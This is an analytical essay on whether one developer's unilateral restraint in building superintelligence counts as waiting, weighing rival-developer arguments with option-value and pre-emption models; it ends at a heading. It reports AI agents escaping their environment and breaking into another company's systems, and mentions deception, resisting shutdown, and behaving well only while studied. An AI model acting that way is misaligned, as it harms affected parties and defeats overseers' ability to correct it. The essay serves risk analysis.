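# Unilateral restraint and rival developers of superintelligence: whether holding back alone counts as waiting

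## The claim that holding back hands the decision to someone else

Unilateral restraint means that one company or state holds back from building superintelligence, whether or not others do the same. The standard reason developers and governments give for rejecting it is that if a careful party stops, a less careful company or a hostile state will build the technology anyway and decide how the world uses it. Sam Altman made a similar argument in a 2015 email to Elon Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, and by late 2026 ministers and chief executives were making it in public.

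If someone else will decide whether to build superintelligence while a developer holds back, holding back doesn't keep the choice open, and it carries catastrophic risks of its own. This conflicts with the ordinary idea of caution, since people usually treat not building a dangerous thing as the safe default, which lets them put off the choice until they know more.

### Superintelligence and what it means to empower one

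Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use almost the same definition and call it the least controversial one available. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is one stage below superintelligence and would match the most competent humans at most mental tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. They add that it could follow AGI quickly, since AI systems that help design better ones would speed up their own improvement.

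The US government now uses "Super Intelligence" in a broader sense. President Trump signed an executive order on September 29, 2026 that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), so in American official documents the phrase covers AI of every strength.

Alignment is the task of making an AI pursue what its developers or users intend. It is hard because developers train an AI instead of writing out its goals, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers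 were correct, but no better at answering correctly. The coin agent's mistake was harmless, but a similar mistake could be dangerous in a system that nobody can correct.

Loss of control is an outcome in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI. It may happen because the AI works against its overseers, for instance by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. It may also happen without any resistance, when people hand over so many important decisions that they cannot take them back. Researchers call this passive loss of control, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) mentions competitive pressure as one reason people would hand over the decisions.

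An episode of the resisting kind took place in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents got out of their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after which OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The damage was small, but Dario Amodei, who runs the competing developer Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a more capable swarm of agents with the same degree of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe.

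Empowering a superintelligence means building it and letting it act or decide on matters that humans can no longer easily take back. Even a brilliant model has little power if it runs on an isolated machine and people check its answers before using them. It gains a great deal of power if it is given access to cloud computers, permission to move money and a role in running the electricity grid. A developer can therefore hold back from building a superintelligence or from handing power to it, and the fear is that rivals will build one and hand it power.

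### Kinds of restraint, and who is doing the restraining

People often confuse unilateral restraint with conditional restraint and coordinated restraint. Under conditional restraint, an actor holds back only if others do, or resumes if they do not follow within a stated time. Under coordinated restraint, several actors agree to hold back together and have some way to check compliance.

Formal models show a difference between stopping alone and stopping if the other side stops. Roussel and colleagues model two states, each of which either races or pauses. They ask how bad a loss of control would have to be, relative to the value of winning safely, before pausing becomes a state's best move. Each state has two thresholds, one for when its rival is pausing and one for when its rival is racing. In the situation they call Trust, each state would pause if its rival paused but race if its rival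 raced. A government in that situation would refuse to stop alone but would agree to stop if its rival did too.

Plans for coordinated restraint already exist in some detail. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal under which the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting development before anyone trains a dangerous system and restricting some AI research. Its case rests on the hope that world leaders would find the will to act once they understood the risks.

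*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses "restraint" in another sense, to mean an American policy of not posing an existential threat to adversaries, even if AI gave the United States the power to do so. A state could follow this policy and still develop AI at full speed.

The "someone else" also depends on who is holding back. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", the someone else was whoever took over his work. A company that stops has competitors at home and abroad, and it cannot make any of them stop. Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy, the published rules for when it would hold back, citing as one reason that competitors were pressing ahead.

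Unlike an employee, a state can bind every developer inside its borders, so it has to worry only about those outside. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made the case against a moratorium for governments by pointing to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. The claim "They will build it anyway" might therefore be true when an employee makes it and false when a government does, so each version needs its own evidence.

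### The claim in its makers' words

In May 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because he worried that China might not pause too and that Americans might then find themselves enslaved to AI under Chinese control.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was less tentative in September 2026, according to Axios: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI.

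The company version is more qualified. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay, called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, and wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He had other reasons too: the benefits of AI are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he wrote, it would stop. (That is a condition about the technology. Since it does not depend on what anyone else does, a stop on those terms would still be unilateral.)

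Critics also recognise the claim. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the risks of AI, summarised it in *Time* in 2023 as the worry that if "we" do not sprint forward, someone less responsible will. She pointed out that "we" sometimes means the West and sometimes a single laboratory.

### The argument in premises

Statements like these leave most of the reasoning unspoken. Here it is in full, with "we" standing for whichever company or state is deciding:

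1. Superintelligence will arrive soon unless someone prevents it.
2. If we hold back, a rival will build and empower it first.
3. The rival is less careful than we are, or has worse aims.
4. Our holding back does not change what the rival does.
5. Our going first would avert the harm.
6. So holding back is not waiting, and caution favours acting.

Premises (2) and (3) together make up what can be called the rival premise.

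Each premise could be false. Premise (1) fails if progress stalls before superintelligence, or if the remaining progress takes many decades. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that progress up to 2030 might slow, continue or accelerate dramatically. By September, Amodei was reporting that it had been drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

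Premise (2) fails if no rival is both able and determined to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is determined to do so, because they do not yet see there the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

Premise (3) fails if the rival would be as careful as we would be and would not put the result to worse use. This is easier to imagine of a competing firm in the same city than of a hostile government.

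Premise (4) fails if the rival would slow down when we do, or is hurrying because we are. *Demonstrating Restraint* raises the possibility that foreign governments will develop AI more and more recklessly to keep pace with the United States.

Premise (5) fails if we lose control of the system we build first, or if the rival builds its own afterwards and does the harm anyway.

The public statements cover only part of this list. Bessent asserts that the Chinese will not pause and treats a Chinese lead as the worst thing that could happen, but he offers no support for premise (5), that an American lead would turn out well. Amodei offers his belief that safe AI is possible. Premise (5) is a stronger claim, because it concerns what this developer would actually manage in a hurry, with a competitor close behind. Some of the people closest to the work are not confident of it. Evan Hubinger, who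 leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

Premise (3) also conflates two different fears. If the fear is that a hostile state will use an obedient superintelligence to dominate everyone else, then who wins matters a great deal. If the fear is loss of control, the builder's nationality hardly matters, because the disaster would harm developer and rival alike. The relevant questions are then how much more careful we are than the rival and whether we would stay more careful while racing. Grace compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person decides to sprint because Bob might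 go for it, and he thinks he can sprint more carefully than Bob. He may well be right about Bob, but the ice can still break under everyone.

Premises (4) and (5) are also in some tension. According to (4), the rival carries on even if we stop. Yet for our going first to avert the harm, it has to change what the rival does, or at least what the rival can do. Both premises can be true, since a superintelligence might give its owner ways to do this that abstaining does not. But the argument is incomplete until someone describes those ways.

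Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time to spend on alignment and let the United States negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that he seemed to assume a lot. For his plan to work, China would have to refrain from starting a preventive war while it was losing the race, and the United States would then have to be able to intimidate China into accepting the regime or overthrow its government at a tolerable cost.

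Finally, the conclusion (6) contains two claims, that holding back is not waiting and that caution favours acting, and one can accept the first while denying the second. If premises (1) and (2) are true, an actor who holds back alone has chosen a course on which the rival answers the question, rather than keeping it open, and should take responsibility for the risks of that course. This does not yet show that caution favours going first, which has its own risks and may be more dangerous than holding back. There are also courses other than these two.

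*Agreements Have a Clock* accepts that a country that holds back alone is exposed to foreign progress. But it argues that both countries benefit if both hold back, as long as each still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. On that view, the exposure is a reason to seek an agreement with the right terms, and the countries race if those terms fail.

People who make this claim do not always conclude that caution means building as fast as possible. By November Bessent was saying that the United States and China would keep competing but had to work together to reduce risks; The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported plans for a dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents. Amodei rejects a pause but, in the same essay, asks for legal speed limits to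 prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

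## When holding back is a way of waiting

Holding back counts as waiting only if it is still possible to act later. A patient who puts off an operation for a year is waiting if the surgeon will still be able to operate then and will know more. If the tumour will be inoperable by spring, putting off the operation for a year means turning it down.

Waiting means keeping a choice open while learning something that bears on it. A developer of superintelligence that holds back must meet three conditions to be waiting in this sense. The choice must still be open at the end, so nobody else can have made it in the meantime. The developer must learn something that could change its mind. It must also be able to resume if the news is good, which requires that it still have its staff, computers and legal permission. The rival premise concerns the first condition. People argue much less about the other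 two, but a halt can fail to meet them even without a rival.

### What a delay is worth

The theory of waiting began with work on preserving wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out the value of leaving a tract of land undeveloped until more is known about it. In their two-period model, a planner can develop the land in the first period, in the second or never, but cannot undo development. The planner does not know at first what the land will be worth if developed or preserved, but will know by the start of the second period.

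As an invented example, suppose that in the second period a development will turn out to be worth either 100 or minus 60, with equal chances, and that wild land is worth nothing either way. The development is worth 20 on average, so a planner who must decide today builds. A planner who can wait until she knows the value builds only if it is 100. She gets 100 half the time and nothing the other half, which averages 50. The difference of 30 is the option value, the value of keeping the choice open until she knows more.

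Option value is E[max(build, preserve)] − max(E[build], E[preserve]), where E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. It is never negative, because a planner who sees the facts first can always ignore them and do what she would have done without them. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. The planner in the example cares only about averages, and she still does better to leave the land alone unless building immediately would earn her more than 30 in the first period.

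Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar idea about business investment in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. They consider a firm that can build a factory but cannot recover the money it spends. Suppose the factory costs 90 and brings in 10 this year. Next year its income will either rise or fall by half, with equal chances, and then stay there for good. The interest rate is 10%. Investing today is worth 110 − 90 = 20 on average, and the standard rule is to make any investment worth more than zero. But a firm that waits a year will build only if the income would be 15, in which case it will make 75. Half of 75, discounted by a year, is about 34. The firm should therefore wait, even though investing today would be profitable on average.

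Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proved that the planner's option value and the firm's are the same quantity. He also showed that postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting and can still choose in light of what they learn. The OECD likewise holds, in its account of cost-benefit analysis, that uncertainty and irreversibility justify delay only if there is also a chance to gather information.

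Both models leave out things that matter for superintelligence. In them, the decision maker owns the site, nobody else can build on it, and delay costs only a period's income. Information about the consequences also arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops anything, an assumption that Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called independent learning. A planner can learn about a valley's fish by counting them. It is much less clear that a developer can learn how a superintelligence behaves without having one. If part of that knowledge comes only from building, a halt cannot provide it, however long the halt lasts.

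The cost of delay may also be far more than a period's income. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people now alive, of whom about 170,000 die every day, and supposes that a superintelligence that works as intended would cure most of what kills them. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 years with it. The best time to wait is

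t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk of killing everyone by launching today, r is the rate at which research shrinks that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Suppose the risk today is 30% and a year of research cuts it to 10%, with further cuts in the same proportion. The formula then gives a wait of about 2.4 years, when the risk is down to about 2%. After that, ordinary deaths cost more than another month of research saves.

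But if research cut the risk by only 5% a year, the best choice under the same formula would be to launch at once and accept the 30%. People would learn too little by waiting to justify the deaths in the meantime. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. Much of the disagreement may come from whom one counts. Bostrom leaves out people not yet born, and he points out that for them even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction. Still, the model shows that even with no rivals, a halt can be not worthwhile because people learn too little during it.

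### What a rival does to the value of waiting

If somebody else can also build on the land, waiting carries the risk of pre-emption, which is a rival's move that removes or devalues the choice an actor was keeping open. The standard model comes from Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, which studies firms that can each adopt a new technology and can see when the others do. In the simplest case, two firms would each like to hold off because adoption gets cheaper with time, but the first to adopt earns more until the other follows.

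Suppose one firm plans to adopt in June. Its rival can take the early profits by adopting in May, which gives the first firm a reason to move in April. The firms keep choosing earlier dates until going first is no more profitable than going second. By then, adoption has come much earlier than either firm wanted.

The same paper includes an exception that people who cite the race tend to leave out. If the gain from going first is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt late together, and neither has a reason to move earlier. So a firm with a rival can still wait, depending on how much the rival would gain by going first.

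Economists later combined the two theories by modeling several competing firms that could each invest in the same uncertain market. A firm alone in such a market waits for a large expected profit, as the factory owner did. Competing firms invest when the expected profit is barely above zero, because a firm that waits for better news loses the market to others, which removes almost all the value of waiting. There are exceptions here too. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, cites a 2002 result by the economist Helen Weeds in which the technology is so uncertain that both firms delay investing, like marathon runners who pace one another and put off the sprint.

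In all these models, the worst that can happen to a firm is fairly mild. A firm that invests too early loses what it spent. A firm that comes second earns less but still gets to invest. A firm that stays out loses nothing if its rival's project fails, and may even gain by learning from the rival's mistakes. This last assumption fits superintelligence worst, because if one laboratory loses control of its system, the disaster harms every developer, including those that held back.

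Tan builds that into a pre-emption game between two players. Let V be the value of winning, I the cost of building, π the chance that the system turns out safe and D the cost of a disaster to each player. In the version where the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares them. A player does better to lead whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. But leading has a positive expected value only if πV is greater than I + (1 − π)D. Tan calls the gap between these thresholds the suicide region. With a building cost of 10, a disaster cost of 1,000 and a 70% chance of safety, each player deploys once the prize is worth more than about 14, although deployment loses on average until the prize is worth about 443. Doubling the disaster cost raises the second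 threshold to about 871 and leaves the first unchanged.

In Tan's AI race, holding back protects nobody. He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where both players survive if neither strikes, so the prospect of a worse war makes a first strike less attractive.

This claim about shared disasters is less general than it looks, because it depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy. The follower's payoff is what happens when the rival deploys, at that moment and with the same odds of disaster. The model includes no payoff for the case in which nobody deploys. Tan acknowledges this and describes the opponent's acceleration as the default in his model.

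It is easy to see what happens without it. Suppose that if we hold back the rival deploys with chance q, and otherwise nobody does. The disaster term no longer cancels completely, and the prize now has to be worth more than [I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D]/π before deploying is the better choice. With the same numbers as before, that is still 14 if the rival is certain to deploy. It is 57 if the chance is 90%, and 229 if the chance is 50%. So even a one-in-ten chance that the rival stays out makes the size of the disaster matter again. (Tan also compares the payoffs at a single moment, and leaves the pricing of the option to wait for later work.)

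Tan describes a case where waiting regains its value. If reliable monitoring shows that a rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, the leader can ignore the rival and consider only whether deployment is worth the risk. The same monitoring may do harm when the leader is about to finish, because a laggard that sees this has a reason to rush out something unsafe.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each develop a technology until they decide to stop, at the risk of a disaster that ruins both. The risk at each moment rises with the front-runner's progress, and the danger ends when both have stopped. A firm keeps going as long as the next stretch of work raises its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster it brings. Early on, that holds no matter what the rival does. Later, each firm would rather stop, but only if the other stops too. Fudenberg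 and Koh suggest that the leading laboratories feel much the same way. They quote Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and who answered "I think so" in January 2026 when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past a definite ceiling, because a firm that stops there knows the other will notice and do the same. In one of the paper's examples, the firms compete for shares of a growing prize. With its illustrative values, the ceiling is about 3.5 units of development, and doubling the basic level of risk lowers it to about 1.7. If the firms instead split the prize evenly whatever they do, the ceiling at the original level of risk is about 1.0, so rivalry makes them go more than three times as far.

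So danger restrains these firms, while Tan's firms ignore how bad the disaster would be. Tan varies the severity of the disaster, while Fudenberg and Koh vary its likelihood. More importantly, Tan's rival goes ahead regardless, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms react to each other. If they can't react, the result is much worse. When news of a stop travels slowly enough, both firms may race forever, and disaster is then certain. The same happens when neither firm much trusts the other to be rational enough to stop.

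In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that stops can never start again. That must make a halt easier for the rival to rely on, but it is hard to call the halt waiting when the firm has kept no choice open. A halt that the firm could reverse would be a better way of waiting, but it would reassure the rival less because the firm could start again.

### A worked example

Go back to the developer whose risk falls from 30% to 10% with a year of research, and give it a rival. If the rival builds during that year, the risk of catastrophe is 50%. Let q be the chance that the rival does so, given that the developer is holding back. If the rival stays out, the developer builds at the end of the year and the risk is 10%. So the risk of waiting is

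(1 − q) × 10% + q × 50% = 10% + 40% × q.

Building now carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, and waiting carries the same risk when q, the chance that the rival builds that year, is 50%. A developer who wants only to avoid catastrophe should wait if q is below 50% and build now if it is above.

In general, the break-even q is (N − W)/(R − W), where N is the risk of building now, W the risk after waiting and R the rival's risk. The answer moves a good deal when the assumptions do:

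| Assumption | Risk of waiting | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|
| The original figures | 10% + 40% × q | 50% |
| Research lowers our risk only to 20% | 20% + 30% × q | 33% |
| The rival's risk is 90% | 10% + 80% × q | 25% |
| The rival's risk is 30% | 10% + 20% × q | 100% |
| Half the time, we see the rival coming and build first at 20% risk | 10% + 25% × q | 80% |

In the fourth row, the rival would be no more dangerous than we are today, and waiting is never the worse choice, even if the rival is certain to build. The rival argument therefore works only if the rival would be more dangerous than we would be if we built now, in a hurry, with a year of research still undone. People who make the argument usually compare the rival's care with their own care at its best.

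In the last row, the developer keeps watch and can restart quickly, so it does not have to sit out the full year while its rival finishes. This raises the break-even from 50% to 80%, even though the developer is no better at safety research than the one in the first row.

So far q has been a fixed number, but a halt may change it. Suppose analysts tell the developer that the rival has a 60% chance of building this year. Waiting then carries a 34% risk, and building now looks better. But the analysts based their estimate on a world in which both sides race, and the rival may be hurrying partly because the developer is. If a halt would lower the chance to 30%, waiting carries a 22% risk and looks better than building now, even with no change in the developer's view of the rival's safety work. The 60% figure was the wrong q for this calculation because it describes what the rival does while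 the developer races.

A halt could also raise q, if the rival sees an opening or hires the staff left idle. Raising q from 40% to 70% would increase the risk of waiting from 26% to 38%. How likely a rival is to arrive first and whether a halt slows it are questions of fact that can't be settled by algebra.

The example favors building now in one respect. It assumes, as premise (5) of the argument does, that the rival can do no more harm once the developer has built its system. If the rival builds a dangerous system anyway, the true risk of building now is higher than 30%, and the break-even q is higher too.

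### Not training and not releasing

A developer can hold back at different points. It may decline to train a stronger model, train one but keep it inside the company, or release one but leave the important decisions to people. Some of these choices meet the conditions for waiting better than others.

Declining to train gives the most protection against one's own mistakes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from developing the technology, whether or not anyone uses it, so keeping a system in the laboratory does not make it safer. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by contrast, new capabilities create profit and risk only after a deployment lag. When the danger starts presumably depends on the system. OpenAI's agents got out of their intended environment in the summer of 2026 without a public launch, which is some evidence that it can start before release.

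A developer that declines to train a system gives up the chance to learn from it. Before AGI exists, Bostrom argues, safety researchers have to work with weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once an AGI system is ready, they can study it directly, run it under tight constraints and use it for safety research. He expects a "safety windfall" at that point, with very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that as the easier problems run out. If he is right, a year's halt before the system exists adds much less safety than a year's halt afterwards.

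Bostrom's motto "swift to harbor, slow to berth" means building a powerful system quickly, then pausing to study it before full deployment. This is plausible, but he assumes how much researchers would learn during the pause, and they would have to keep a dangerous system under control while they examined it. A system capable enough to be worth studying might also be capable enough to behave well only while being studied. Some useful learning doesn't require a stronger model. Governments can work out how to inspect data centres, and researchers can find out why present models misbehave. A training halt is a form of waiting if people do this kind of work during it, though they may learn slowly, but not if they stop work altogether.

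Resuming after a training halt is also harder than it sounds. Bostrom worries that a pause meant to be brief could become a permanent ban, which would remove the option to resume. He also worries that chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, so that the first training run afterwards would make a sudden and more dangerous leap. Developers could still resume in that case, but doing so would be a worse option than it was before.

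Holding back a finished model does better on both counts, because the developer could release it next week and can test it in the meantime. In Bostrom's model of such testing, the decision maker does not know where the chance of catastrophe lies between 1% and 99%. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, the developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. These tests can distinguish a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but rarely a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even so, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, which does better than any launch date fixed in advance.

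That is a very clear case of waiting, provided that somebody is prepared to act on the results. Bostrom adds that the value of testing depends on whether decision makers are willing and able to let the tests decide. For example, if a company will release its system in March whatever the tests show, it can't use what it learns from them in February.

A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability, and a developer that stops work to run tests uses up its lead. Bostrom calls this burning the lead. He rather likes it, because it needs no new authority to enforce it and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he also thinks that nobody can be sure who is ahead at present, and that whoever is ahead leads by only a few months. A developer that holds back alone can therefore really wait, but only for a short time. By Bostrom's estimates, that is enough for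 the first burst of safety progress and perhaps part of the year of fast progress that follows.

Keeping a model secret also affects rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* looks at firms that have agreed to pace themselves while each can see only what the other has released. The longer the lag between having a capability and showing it, the larger the lead a firm can build by cheating before its rival responds, and so the more tempting it is to cheat. From outside, a developer that withholds a strong model out of caution looks just like one that is secretly using it to get ahead. If rivals suspect the second and speed up, the cautious developer's q rises and its safe year becomes less safe. It could reduce that problem by letting outsiders see the test results, or at least by disclosing that the model exists.

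### Keeping the AI but withholding authority

The remaining kind of restraint is to have a very capable AI without empowering it, so that its proposals need human approval and people keep the power to refuse.

Rivals make this hard to keep up, even if none of them is about to build anything new. Suppose two freight companies have equally good AI, but managers at the first approve each change of price and route, while the second lets its AI make changes every minute, all night. If the AI's judgement is good, the second company will take the first one's customers, and the first company's managers will have to justify insisting on approving everything. An army whose officers confirm each target faces the same problem against an army whose AI fires as soon as it is confident, and the stakes are higher.

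Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) build a theory of passive loss of control around this in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They expect AI to become better and faster than people at choosing investments, managing supplies and reading markets, which would put firms that insist on strict human oversight at a disadvantage, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive". Eventually, they expect, those who resist will be displaced by those who don't. They expect the same in government and culture, and think a loss in one area would weaken people's ability to defend the others. For instance, a state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, whose work it no longer needs.

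Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes how a company might gradually give AI more control. At first people check everything the AI produces, but after months without a correction they drop the checks to save time. Once an AI has spent a year writing good advertisements from detailed instructions, the company simply asks it to produce a new campaign based on past successes. Broader tasks require more power, so the company gives the AI access to bank accounts, control over other AIs and the right to hire and fire. Hendrycks expects competition, "be it economic or national", to drive this process, and expects companies and countries that resist it to lose to those that go along.

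Nobody in that story decides to empower the AI. Each step is small, and most look reversible. But Hendrycks argues that some AIs would work their way into power grids, financial systems and people's private lives, where switching them off does real damage. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also warns that their influence could grow in ways people cannot reverse. Kulveit and colleagues add that once firms expect AI to take over a task, they stop training people to do it. After a few years, managers may still have the formal right to take the decision back, but nobody at the firm will know how to make it.

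The year without a correction also shows only that the AI did well at tasks like the ones it had while people were checking. It is weak evidence of what the AI will do with a bank account and no supervision, just as the coin-collecting agent's perfect record didn't predict how it would behave once somebody moved the coin.

The case that this pressure is strong rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. That reasoning works best for firms in a competitive market, which can go bankrupt within a year or two, whereas states seldom collapse because their ministries are slow. A state can also take much of the pressure off its own firms by requiring all of them to keep a human in charge of certain decisions, so that none loses business at home by doing so. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that companies getting rich from AI will lobby against such rules, and that no one yet has a concrete and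 plausible plan for stopping the process. They may be right about the lobbying, but an AI's fast decisions are useful only if they are good, and a few expensive failures might give human approval some commercial value again.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI systems will keep improving without interruption. The pressure to delegate therefore cannot be used as separate proof that restraint is hopeless. If the leading developers stopped making AI more capable, the gap between supervised and unsupervised firms would stop growing, or at least grow more slowly.

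A country that has a very capable AI and has managed to withhold authority from it has more options than a country that never built one. If a rival hands its army over to an AI, the first country can respond within days, by delegating some of its own defence or by asking its AI for a better idea. The second would need years, and would have to do its safety research during an emergency. The first can also keep learning from the actual system while it waits, which the second cannot do. By the conditions set out at the start, withholding authority is the best candidate for a form of restraint that counts as waiting.

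More options don't necessarily make a country safer, though. Once a system exists, it can escape, thieves or spies can steal it, and a later government with different ideas about who should be in charge of what can take control of it. And because delegating would take only days, the country will be tempted to do it in the first bad crisis, when people are frightened and have the least time to think. A country that never built the system can't delegate to it in a panic, but it is still exposed to the panic of other countries. Which position is better depends partly on the rival and partly on how well a government can keep its own commitments.

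Whether holding back counts as waiting also depends on whether the people in charge could still say no in practice. A general who signs whatever the AI puts in front of him has already handed over authority, even if he officially makes the decisions. To keep the choice open, his country has to keep training officers who could do the job without the AI, let them overrule it now and then, and accept being somewhat slower than an enemy that doesn't take these steps.

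## How the rival premise turns caution into a case for action

If holding back alone leaves the decision to a rival, a developer who fears superintelligence might conclude that it should hurry. The writer Scott Alexander wants to keep open a fallback like this, called "plan C". The companies that care most about safety would accelerate as fast as they could, build a dangerous system well ahead of everyone else, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful companies overtook them. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that this sounds much wiser than openly racing for dominance but amounts to the same thing.

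Alexander reaches plan C by adding a belief about what other companies will do, not by caring less about the danger. An outsider would see the same companies training the same models either way. Whether that belief can turn caution into a reason to build depends on what caution requires. The best-known attempt to spell this out is the precautionary principle, from environmental policy.

### The weak principle and the strong one

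Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, uncertainty doesn't justify inaction. Governments adopted a version of this in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that when the environment faces serious or irreversible damage, a "lack of full scientific certainty" does not justify putting off cost-effective precautions. By this standard, a government may regulate AI before anyone has proved that a misaligned system would cause a catastrophe, and it may take steps against a rival's AI before anyone has proved that the rival is building it. The weak form permits action against either danger but provides no way to decide which one to act on.

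The strong form is more demanding. In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, declared that whoever proposes a risky activity should bear the burden of proof. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) takes the strong form to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation expensive. This seems at first to rule out building superintelligence, since nobody can show that it would be safe.

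Sunstein objects that the strong form "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", an argument he developed further in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Requiring years of testing protects patients from bad drugs, but other patients die waiting for good ones. Strict limits on arsenic in tap water may make the water so expensive that people dig private wells, which can contain more arsenic. Sunstein calls these dangers substitute risks. The strong form would therefore rule out a ban that might create substitute risks, as well as the activity being banned.

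A rival's superintelligence would be a substitute risk, and the closest comparison is probably private wells. A regulator can make the public water supply as clean as it likes, but it doesn't control the wells people dig in their own gardens. Similarly, a company can stop its own training runs and still leave everyone exposed to somebody else's.

Defenders of the precautionary principle have a good answer to many of Sunstein's examples, but it is less useful here. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that he assumes any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and in cases such as asbestos, doing nothing was the much worse mistake. If the rival premise is true, there is a severe danger on both sides, and neither can be dismissed as an ordinary drawback of regulation.

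### Which world to compare with

Calling an act risky means comparing it with what would happen if the actor did nothing. People often assume, without noticing, that this baseline is the world as it is today. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) point out that "status quo" can mean either the present state of affairs or whatever will result if we do not intervene. Usually the two are similar enough that nobody needs to choose between them.

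The rival premise changes what we compare building with. Take the developer from the worked example, whose system would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe if it built now. Compared with a world that has no superintelligence, building adds 30 percentage points of risk. But if a rival is certain to build a system with a 50% risk, and the developer would prevent that by going first, building lowers the risk by 20 percentage points. Building now looks like the precaution, even though the developer is no better at alignment.

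The second baseline is the right one for making a decision, because keeping today's world isn't an option if the rival is going to build. But it is much harder to know than the present, because it is a forecast of what a secretive competitor will do, and a developer that wants to build benefits from a gloomy forecast. Two developers can also each treat the other's programme as the baseline, so that each sees its own as a precaution and neither thinks it is adding risk.

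Which option counts as inaction depends on who is deciding. A company can hold back by doing nothing, but a government whose companies are already training large models would need laws, inspectors and penalties to halt them. Steel similarly argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that regulating toxic chemicals is something an agency does, so nobody can defend it as merely refraining from harm. Under a rule of doing nothing when in doubt, the company would therefore have to stop, and the government would have to let it continue.

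Sunstein thinks the strong principle seems helpful only because people consider just some of the risks. They notice the dangers that come easily to mind and dwell on how bad an outcome would be while ignoring how likely it is. Those habits might make someone overlook the rival, but they might also make someone think only about the rival, since a hostile government with a superintelligence is at least as easy to picture as a failure of alignment.

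### Three rules and one table

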